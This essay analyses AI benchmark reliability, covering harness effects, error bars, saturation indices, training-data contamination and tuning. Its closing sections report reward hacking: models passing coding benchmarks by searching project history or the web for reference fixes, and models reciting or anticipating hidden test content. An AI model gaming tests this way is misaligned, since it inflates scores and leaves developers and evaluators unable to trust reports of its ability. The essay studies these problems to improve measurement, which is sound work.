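Each task has about 27 checkpoints. A program grades them at the end, except for a small part of the score that another model grades. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, while its partial score is the share of points it earns, averaged across tasks. The best agent at release, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8% in the same run. This means it earned an average of about 43% of the points on the tasks it did not complete.

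*OSWorld 2.0* argues for partial credit because a single pass mark gives an agent that did nothing the same score as one that missed only the final check. This is a good reason to use partial credit for tracking progress. But an expense claim with the right receipts and the wrong total is of little use to an employer unless a person finds and fixes the error. Partial scores and completion rates can also rank models differently. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%).

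*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This is a partial score, so it can't be compared with the full-completion score of 20.6% from three months earlier. The earlier partial score of 54.8% is not a proper comparison either, because the new score comes from a later version of the benchmark and covers only the tasks that work without internet access. On the same subset, the announcement lists 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra's lead is fairly small. The announcement gives no full-completion score, and one can't be calculated from the partial score. An average of 72.6% could come from an agent that finished nearly three-quarters of the tasks and did nothing on the rest, or from one that got nearly three-quarters of the way through every task and finished none.

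### Unclear goals, colleagues and the cost of errors

A worker often has to find out what the client or manager wants. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the model one complete set of instructions and collect the result, with no questions or feedback in between. OSWorld 2.0 includes a simulated user who can answer questions, but only six of its 108 tasks depend on the agent knowing when to ask. GDPval also excludes tasks that involve communication between people or a lot of unwritten knowledge, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require teamwork or contact with the client, such as tutoring.

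The builders admit most of this. Patwardhan and colleagues call GDPval a limited first version and plan to make later ones more interactive. Mazeika and colleagues accept that a model with a perfect score on their index might still do worse than people at work the index leaves out. They exclude such work partly so that every model gets the same project, since a live client would treat each model differently. The simulated user in OSWorld 2.0 is a reasonable compromise, although it can answer only from what the annotators wrote for it.

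The cost of errors is a more serious omission, because a pass rate counts a clumsy sentence and a dangerous instruction equally. About 3% of GPT-5's losses on GDPval were catastrophic, or a little under 2% of everything it produced. An expert's time on an average task cost $361. If a firm used GPT-5's work without checking it, catastrophic errors costing an average of about $20,000 each would cancel the whole saving, and one wrong diagnosis could easily cost more. Experts who review the work should catch many of these errors, but their review reduces the saving to the amount given by the time formula.

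*OSWorld 2.0* addresses this problem for some of its tasks by checking for harmful side effects. One agent published a software project as instructed but exposed a secret access key in the process. Another noticed that the disk was almost full but still downloaded a large set of audio files, which filled it.

### Whether scores predict productivity or earnings

The economic figures published with these benchmarks are calculated, not measured in real work. GDPval's time savings come from the formula above, and the researchers did not test how much time people saved when they used the models in their jobs. The "dollars earned" on the Remote Labor Index are the prices of the human work, and no client paid for a model's version. The index's measure of cost savings uses the lower of the human's price and the cost of an acceptable AI version for each project. This leaves out the money spent on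 failed attempts and on finding out which ones failed. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 budget on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950 including failed attempts, compared with an average project price of roughly $600.

Brand and Burnham expect models that improve on such benchmarks to become more useful in practice, mainly as assistants that take over separate tasks while people spend more time planning and checking. This is plausible, but it is a judgement, and they give no data on output or pay. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence about ability, based on over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET. It found that AI had improved gradually across many kinds of work, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. That makes it less likely that the rise in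 GDPval scores is peculiar to its own tasks. But the workers were rating model outputs, so the study does not show how much more a firm would get done.

Economic statistics have also changed over the same period. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers, beyond what they paid for it. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* presents its index alongside more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. Companies may have their own reasons for blaming AI, and any two quantities that rise over the same two years will appear related. Both benchmarks rose too, so the totals can't show whether 85% or 16% is the better guide to the economy.

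Patwardhan and colleagues argue that evidence of economic effects will always come late, because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. They say a direct test of ability can give an earlier warning. This is a good reason to run the tests, but it also makes it hard to count a high score without any economic effect against them. Comparing occupations would be more informative than comparing totals. GDPval already reports win rates for each of its 44 occupations, so researchers could check whether output per worker or pay has changed most in the occupations where models win most often.

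## Scoring a test and telling when it is saturated

A published score depends on the model, the harness, the budget, the number of attempts and the grader. It also depends on luck, because a different set of similar questions would have produced a slightly different score. Both the test setup and luck matter when deciding whether a benchmark is saturated. Two models may seem far apart because they ran in different harnesses, or equally good because the test has too few questions to separate them.

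### What moves a score besides the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives Astra's scores as 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. Both results were published on the same day in September 2026.

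The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The higher one comes from the Provider Adapter, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Each score is the best from six settings for how much the model reasons. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% in the Standard harness for $40,705 and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter for $18,817. Even with reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter.

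OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long, and the model scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

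Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this mistake, which TNW had also made. Astra's comparable score, in the Standard harness, was 62.7%. But TNW's headline overstates the harness's effect. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with settings much like those behind Astra's 99.9%, and on public games that seem easier than the ones behind the 7.8%, so the harness alone can't explain Astra's result.

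ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. OpenAI argues that testers should use the same settings as its products. The Standard harness is better for ranking models, while the Provider Adapter is a better guide to what Astra can do.

A better harness can be cheaper on GAIA too. The Princeton group's page *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* lists a score of 74.55% for $178.20 in the group's own harness, HAL Generalist Agent, and 30.91% for $451.84 in HF Open Deep Research. Those scores are 123 and 51 correct answers out of 165. More reasoning did not raise the score in either harness. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)* lists 70.91% for $179.86 and 30.91% for $535.00. According to *GAIA Benchmark*, the much weaker model DeepSeek V3 scored 36.36% in HAL Generalist Agent for $4.97. That beats Sonnet 4.5's score in HF Open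 Deep Research at about a ninetieth of the cost.

Spending more on the model itself may also improve the score very little. With high reasoning in HAL Generalist Agent, Claude Opus 4 answered one more GAIA question than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and cost $666 instead of $122. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the paper behind these pages, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. More reasoning left accuracy the same or reduced it in 21 of them.

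Even a shared harness can favour one developer's models. On Online Mind2Web, which tests how well models use websites, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in a harness called BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. Faults also cause some differences in scores. If a harness hits a provider's limit on requests and does not retry, the benchmark records a wrong answer. Together AI, a provider, began serving a newer version of DeepSeek R1 under the old name, so results from before and after the switch are not comparable.

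The same model can score higher if it is given more attempts at each question. Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 72.57% on GAIA for OpenAI's Deep Research, based on agreement among 64 attempts at each question. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. If its attempts are independent, the majority of five will be right 68% of the time. Taking a majority vote is a legitimate way to use a model, but someone who runs it once will get only the 60% accuracy.

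Grading can matter as much as any of this, as it did for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. Kapoor and colleagues found a subtler problem on AssistantBench, another web benchmark. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank if the model could not find an answer, but the harness's instructions were to return some text and set a separate flag. Some models returned their reason for not answering, and the grader treated it as an answer.

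### How large a gap has to be

The *standard error* of a score measures how far it is likely to be from the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from such a supply. If a model answers a share *s* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error is

√(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

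A score of 96% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, and a score of 93% has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, or 2.3 points. Two equally good models would differ by more than 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time, so a gap must reach about 4.5 points, or nine questions, to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

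The gap here is three points, or six questions. Equally good models would differ by at least that much nearly one time in five. The models could still differ in ability, since the data are consistent with anything from a 7.5-point lead for the first model to a 1.5-point lead for the second. With about 440 questions, the difference between the same two scores would be statistically significant.

Part of the error comes from the choice of questions and part from randomness in the model's answers. Having the model answer each question several times reduces only the second part. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly between zero and one across the questions. Averaging two answers per question reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half. The reduction can't exceed two-thirds, however many answers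 are averaged.

Testers can also make the answers less random by lowering the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how often it picks a less likely word. Miller advises against this. If a model answers a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time, a temperature of zero makes it right every time, and if it answers correctly 40% of the time, a temperature of zero makes it wrong every time. The answers no longer vary, but the score depends more on which questions the test contains.

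Many testers never measure this randomness. Kapoor and colleagues ran most of their tests only once because some cost thousands of dollars per model. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

The simple formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, are 250 problems in several languages, and a model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in another. Miller found that allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The standard error roughly tripled on DROP, where 9,622 questions share 588 passages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40%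 to 60% too small.

Even a correct standard error accounts only for random variation. GPQA Diamond's questions were selected because two specialists agreed with the answer key, so they are not a random sample of science questions. An error bar around Astra's 62.7% would also not show that another harness could produce 99.9%.

### Comparing answers item by item

When two models answer the same questions, a tester can compare them on each question instead of comparing only their total scores. This usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them because models tend to get the same questions wrong. If the test happens to contain many hard questions, both models will probably score lower, and the difference between their scores will change less than either score.

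In the GPQA Diamond example, one model misses eight questions and the other misses 14. Only the questions that one model answers correctly and the other misses help to show which is better.

| Misses in common | Questions only the better model gets right | Questions only the other gets right | Gap needed to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 8 | 4.6 points |
| 5 | 9 | 3 | 3.4 points |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | 2.4 points |

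The observed gap is three points in every row, but only the last row gives good evidence that one model is better. In that row, the better model is right on all six questions that only one model answers correctly. If the two models were equally good, there would be about a 3% chance of one of them winning all six. The method doesn't help when the models miss none of the same questions.

When two models' scores vary equally from question to question, the variance of the difference falls by a proportion equal to the correlation between the scores, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Miller gives this reduction as a third, but that seems to be an arithmetic slip, since the paper's own formula gives a half. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that testers who also average repeated answers can detect differences several times smaller in controlled experiments.

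This comparison requires each model's result on every question, but developers' announcements usually give only totals. Kapoor and colleagues publish their full logs, so readers can make the comparison for their tests. One error bar beside each model on a leaderboard is not a substitute, because the precision of a comparison depends on which two models are compared.

### Putting a number on saturation

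Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues showed in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) that saturation was already common. Akhtar and colleagues cite them for the observation that scores on popular benchmarks often rise quickly after release and then level off. The 2022 study did not define saturation numerically or analyse its causes. Akhtar and colleagues attempted both in their 2026 paper.

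Their index starts with the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, and divides it by the standard error of that gap:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *m*)

The saturation index is then exp(−*R*²). It equals one when the first and fifth models have the same score, and falls towards zero as the gap grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of at least 0.9 very high, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and anything smaller very low.

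An ordinary standard error would use the actual number of questions, *n*, but by default the index uses a smaller effective number, *m*, equal to the square root of *n*. Suppose the highest and fifth-highest scores on GPQA Diamond are 96% and 93%. The test has 198 questions, so *m* is about 14, the standard error of the gap is 8.6 points, *R* is 0.35, and the index is about 0.88, or "high". With all 198 questions, *R* is 1.31 and the index is about 0.18, or "low".

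Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root of the number of questions because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. If they had used the actual number, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would almost never appear saturated. But that is partly because large benchmarks can detect small differences. If the first and fifth models scored 96% and 95% on 10,000 independent questions, the gap would be 3.4 ordinary standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. Yet the default index, which uses the square root, would be 0.89, so the benchmark would count as highly saturated.

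The paper reports that using the actual number of questions keeps the benchmarks in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of them stay in the same category. Using the top three models instead of the top five keeps 48.3% in the same category. The index is therefore reasonable for ranking benchmarks by how closely their best models cluster, but a label such as "high" means little without the settings used to assign it.

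The labels also fit poorly with the paper's own test, which treats the top models as alike if the gap between them is less than 1.96 standard errors. The gap is that small whenever the index is above about 0.02, which includes most of the "low" range. On Humanity's Last Exam, the top five models were 11.4 points apart and the index was 0.22. Akhtar and colleagues say that the exam still separates models well, but the gap is only 1.23 of their standard errors, so their test treats the models as alike. Their description is right, because the gap is nearly nine ordinary standard errors with all 2,500 questions, and the test contradicts it because their standard error is inflated.

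### Sixty benchmarks compared

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, taken mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. They rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. Age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and those with more questions less so. Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference, and neither did asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice.

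The result for size follows partly from the formula, which gives a larger benchmark a lower index even if its models' scores are just as close together. If the first and fifth scores are 96% and 93%, the default index is 0.88 with 198 questions and 0.42 with 10,000. The finding therefore isn't independent evidence that models take longer to reach the top of a large benchmark. The advice to write more questions is still sound, because more questions make a test more precise.

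The evidence that older benchmarks are more likely to be saturated is weak. About 43% of benchmarks released in the previous 24 months were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than 60 months old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Age had a more consistent effect in a regression that included the other features. That regression explained 88% of the variation, but this is less impressive than it seems because it used many predictors and only 60 data points. The sample may also be missing the most saturated old benchmarks, which would hide part of the trend. Benchmarks taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them, and developers have little reason to keep reporting a test that every model passes.

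Only four of the 60 benchmarks kept their test data private, too few to show whether privacy helps. Even if privacy halved the rate of saturation, from about 50% to 25%, there would be about a one-in-four chance that two or more of the four were saturated, which would look like no benefit. But in slides about the study, Akhtar and colleagues list private test sets under "Myth Busting" and say they have no protective effect. The paper's advice, that builders should not rely on private data alone, is more careful and easier to defend. Private data still guards against contamination, whether or not it delays saturation.

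According to the abstract, expert-written questions make benchmarks more resistant to saturation. Benchmarks with these questions were less saturated than others of comparable age, but the paper acknowledges that age still complicates the comparison because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average.

A more basic limitation is that the index measures only how close together the scores are, while saturation also requires them to be near the ceiling. The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, even if that score is low. LiveBench, a benchmark whose builders regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%. The paper labels this "very high saturation", though its text describes it as stagnation.

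*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) used the same index and found a similar pattern across types of task. Highly saturated mathematics benchmarks had nearly perfect top scores, but most writing benchmarks were highly saturated with top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar suggests that no model can score perfectly on writing because the right answer depends on readers' tastes. This is plausible, but noisy grading or a weakness that current models share would produce the same pattern. It is therefore unclear how many of the 29 benchmarks are stagnant rather than saturated.

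Harness effects make the index even less reliable. The scores come from public leaderboards, which Akhtar and colleagues note often use different set-ups from one another. If one of the five models had a much better harness than the others, the spread would widen and the benchmark would look less saturated. The index works best as a quick screen. Before retiring a benchmark, its builders should compare the top models question by question under similar conditions and check the remaining failures for faulty items.

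### How long the benchmarks lasted

The table gives early and more recent top scores for five hard benchmarks, as published by September 2026.

| Benchmark | Early score | More recent top score |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 15%, GPT-4 with plug-ins (2023) | Above 89% (April 2026) |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8%, GPT-4 (November 2023) | 87.7%, Grok 4 (2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.0%, o1 (early 2025) | About 38% (around the end of 2025) |
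| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 98%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.43%, GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |

The early ARC-AGI-3 score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Both GPQA Diamond scores come from Akhtar and colleagues, and the recent figure for Humanity's Last Exam is calculated from the spread and standard error they report. Newer models have probably beaten the recent scores on these two benchmarks.

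The recent GAIA figure comes from Steel.dev, whose list includes entries from the official leaderboard for the 300 questions with withheld answers. Many of the leading entries combine several models, so the rise from 15% reflects better harnesses as well as better models. Several entries score between 86% and 89%, but with 300 questions, a gap at that level must be about five points to be statistically significant, so the benchmark can't reliably rank them. These scores may be near GAIA's true ceiling, but nobody can tell how near without a recent audit of its questions.

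OpenAI recently announced that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) gives the earlier score and reports that the set was corrected from 50 problems to 43 between the two scores. Each of the 43 problems is worth 2.3 percentage points, so Astra solved all but one. The test has almost no room left to show that a later model is better.

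On ARC-AGI-3, top scores rose from under 1% to 99.9% in about half a year, but only in the Provider Adapter. One model reaching the ceiling does not make the test saturated, and that model, Astra, still scores 37 points below the maximum in the Standard harness.

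## Why scores reach the ceiling so quickly

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 98% in fourteen months. Models may have become much better at mathematics, but scores can also rise because answers leaked into the training data, because developers tuned their models to the test, or because a model passed without doing the work. Even without these problems, steady improvement would bring scores on most benchmarks close to the maximum within a few years, since each benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty.

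### Steady improvement on a narrow test

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place models and benchmarks on a single scale. They assume that a model's score follows a logistic curve, which is flat near 0% and 100% and steep in between:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steeper if the items are similar in difficulty.

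With a slope of one, each unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. A score of 10% means odds of one to nine, and 90% means nine to one, so going from 10% to 90% requires an 81-fold rise in the odds, or 4.4 units of ability. To convert this into time, suppose that one unit is a doubling of the length of task a model can complete. Ho and colleagues cite research suggesting that this length doubled about every seven months until 2024 and has doubled about every four months since.

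| Difficulty of the items | Units from 10% to 90% | At 4 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 4.4 | 18 months | 31 months |
| Spread evenly over 8 doublings | 7.6 | 30 months | 53 months |
| Spread evenly over 16 doublings | 13.3 | 53 months | 93 months |

A wider range of task lengths keeps a test useful for longer, but it soon becomes impractical. If the shortest task takes a person ten minutes, doubling that length eight times gives a task of about 43 hours, and doubling it sixteen times gives one of more than five years of full-time work.

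Most benchmark builders have reasons to keep the range of difficulty narrow. They leave out items that current models already solve, as the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam did, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that few people can write very hard ones. The remaining items are often just beyond the best current models, where the steep part of the curve begins. Item-level estimates in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) also place each subject's benchmarks in distinct ranges of difficulty.

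Making the whole test harder delays saturation without making the test useful for longer. At four months per doubling, if the best model starts at 1% instead of 10%, it takes about ten months to reach 10%. During that time, nearly every model scores close to zero. Going from 10% to 90% still takes 18 months.

The curve also explains why the best models' scores converge. Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the leading models gain 0.55 units a year. The tenth model was therefore about four months, or one doubling, behind the first. A model one doubling behind scores 27% when the leader scores 50%, but 95% when the leader scores 98%. A test of 198 questions is usually too small to establish a three-point gap.

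A slope of one is only an illustration, and real scores can rise faster or more slowly than it predicts. At that slope, scores on Humanity's Last Exam would have risen from 8% to 38% in about eight months, but the rise took nearly a year. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 5% to 98% in 14 months instead of the predicted 27. Correcting faulty problems may have contributed to this faster rise, or the problems may be unusually similar in difficulty. Mathematical ability may also have grown faster than general ability.

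### Training on what a program can check

Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes successful approaches more likely. This works well for code, which a program can test, and for mathematics problems with a definite answer. Benchmark builders like the same problems because they are easy to grade, so the abilities that are easiest to train are also the ones benchmarks measure most often.

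Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares progress on four measures: a general index of benchmark scores, the length of software task that models can complete, an index of mathematics results, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. Progress on the first three sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Progress on the WeirdML index did not speed up. Epoch AI notes that the first three measures draw mainly on programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check.

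This fits the explanation but is a weak test of it, because none of the four measures isolates work that a program cannot check. WeirdML is graded automatically, so progress on it should have accelerated too if automatic checking were enough. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has neglected WeirdML's unusual conditions, which allow five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. Reasoning models also use more computation when they answer, so it is hard to tell how much of their advantage comes from training.

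A better test would compare progress over the same period on work that programs can check and work that they cannot. The explanation does not easily account for GDPval, where human experts judge office work and the top score rose from 47.6% in 2025 to 84.9% by April 2026. Either training on checkable work also improves performance on work that programs cannot check, or something else is also speeding up progress.

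This kind of training does improve the skill being practiced, such as repairing code, but the model's other abilities may not improve at the same rate.

### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a description of a real bug or missing feature and the project's code from before a programmer addressed it. The model must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI chose the tasks in 2024 from a pool of 1,699 in the original SWE-bench, after three engineers had reviewed each of the 1,699. The programmers' solutions are public, so they can easily end up in training data.

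OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for such contamination. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original solution or exact details of the task description. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Because GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. The results are convincing evidence that the models had been trained on some of the tasks, but they do not show how many points this added to the models' scores.

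Contamination may inflate scores moderately on SWE-bench Verified and much more on other benchmarks. According to *BenchChecker* (2026), allowing for it lowers the success rates of the ten best submissions by up to 11.8% of their original value on SWE-bench Verified, and by up to 55.9% on the similar Multi-SWE-bench. The average drop there was about 20% for easy bugs and 40% for medium ones, evidently because memory helps most on tasks that a model would otherwise fail.

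Some models recite test items without being asked. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which have not had the training that turns them into assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote other questions from the same tests, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and in one item it repeated a typing error from the original.

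When the researchers gave no credit for recited items, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first to last among the four models. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This adjustment is harsh because a model might have solved some of the recited items anyway, but it also misses items that a model remembers without reciting.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were trained on different data and tested on six benchmarks. The model averaged 42.5% after training on 15,000 clean examples, 53.3% after training on a slightly smaller set that included every benchmark item three times, and 61.2% after training on 1.2 million clean examples. Even such heavy contamination raised scores less than a large amount of ordinary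 training did, although larger models may memorise more.

Fresh questions of the same difficulty are a good test for contamination, since a model that relied on memory should do worse on them. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) describes an early example from Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021, about when GPT-4's training data ended, and did much worse on later ones.

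*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a related test on newer models. The researchers hid one option in a multiple-choice question and asked the model to supply it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 supplied the missing option much less often for newly generated problems than for public ones. The researchers suspect that some sets of options follow a pattern that reveals the missing one, so a correct guess doesn't prove that the model memorized the problem.

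### Tuning without leaked answers

A developer can fit a model to a benchmark without training on any of its items, for instance by writing similar practice tasks or teaching the model the expected answer format. Bean and colleagues point out that this can happen even if developers act in good faith. When everyone measures progress on the same test, developers keep the methods that suit it.

Chance also raises reported scores. Suppose a developer builds twenty versions of a model, all of which would score 90% on an unlimited supply of questions, and tests each on 198 questions. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 94%. Versions of the same model share many errors, so the real gain would be smaller, but a developer who always keeps the highest scorer will tend to overestimate its ability.

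Keeping the test items private does not prevent tuning, as long as developers know what kind of question to expect and can see their scores. If tuning were the main cause of saturation, heavily used benchmarks should saturate sooner than others of the same age. Akhtar and colleagues found only a weak link between citations and saturation after allowing for age, and it could easily be due to chance. This is only modest evidence against tuning as the main cause, because citations are a rough measure of how hard developers try to raise a score.

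Changing a familiar task slightly is a more direct test. DeepSWE has 113 programming tasks. According to Epoch AI, its builders wrote them from scratch and never added them to the public projects. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 of them. In tests for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

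These drops suggest that the models had adapted to the original tasks, but the altered tasks may also be harder. The researchers could check this by testing a model finished before DeepSWE appeared. If its score fell just as much, familiarity with the original tasks would be a poor explanation.

It can also be hard to tell tuning from contamination. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests on nine of 63 tasks. Its predecessor did so on one. An AI judge made these counts, and some of the requirements may have been guessable. In one task, the model had to harmonise a chorale, and it named the four vocal ranges in the hidden tests. Music textbooks give conventional ranges for each voice, so a model that had learned them might get close without having seen the tests. The increase from one task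 to nine is harder to explain by guessing.

Testers can also check whether scores on a benchmark rise after its release by more than the same models' results on other benchmarks would predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which could detect contamination or tuning but could not distinguish between them. If a model recites benchmark text word for word that was not in its prompt, that is much stronger evidence of a leak.

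### Passing the test by a shortcut

Sometimes a model finds the answer during the test. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward or score in a way the designer did not intend. Over one weekend, the company Poolside saw a training run of its model Laguna M.1 jump by 20%, to about 64%, on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* explains that the team became suspicious because scores on other benchmarks had not changed. The model had searched the project's stored history and found the reference solutions.

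Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a larger study for Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and judged that in 63% of the successful ones, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web. When Cursor removed the project history and blocked most internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

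The 63% figure makes the problem look larger than it is. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of Opus 4.8's score, but sealing the environment lowered the score by only 14. If the model's other successes were unaffected, it could pass, without looking up the answer, roughly three-quarters of the tasks where it had retrieved the fix. It may have remembered some of those fixes from training, which sealing doesn't prevent. Sealing also blocks legitimate help from the internet, so looking up fixes may have added less than 14 points.

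On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages, Jain gives results for three versions of Opus at their highest reasoning setting:

| Model | Ordinary environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |

From Opus 4.6 to 4.8, the score rose by about 15 points in the ordinary environment and six in the sealed one. About 60% of the apparent improvement therefore depended on access that the sealed environment removed. This effect varies with the model and the prompt. GPT-5.5 lost only 3.4 points at its highest listed setting, and models tried more shortcuts when Cursor told them to work without stopping.

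### Faulty tasks and false ceilings

Faulty tasks can also stop scores from rising even as ability improves. In the six months before OpenAI's audit, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. With a slope of one and a doubling every four months, it should have reached about 93%.

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in at least 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covered a single bug, but the tests covered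 three that the original programmer had fixed together.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full benchmark, so the highest possible score would be about 84% if no model could pass them. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were invalid, depending on how strictly reviewers judged them.

With a ceiling of 84%, a model that scores 80.9% solves about 97% of the sound tasks. Measured against that ceiling, the six-month rise represents about five months of progress at the assumed rate. The slowdown is therefore not evidence that models had stopped improving at programming.

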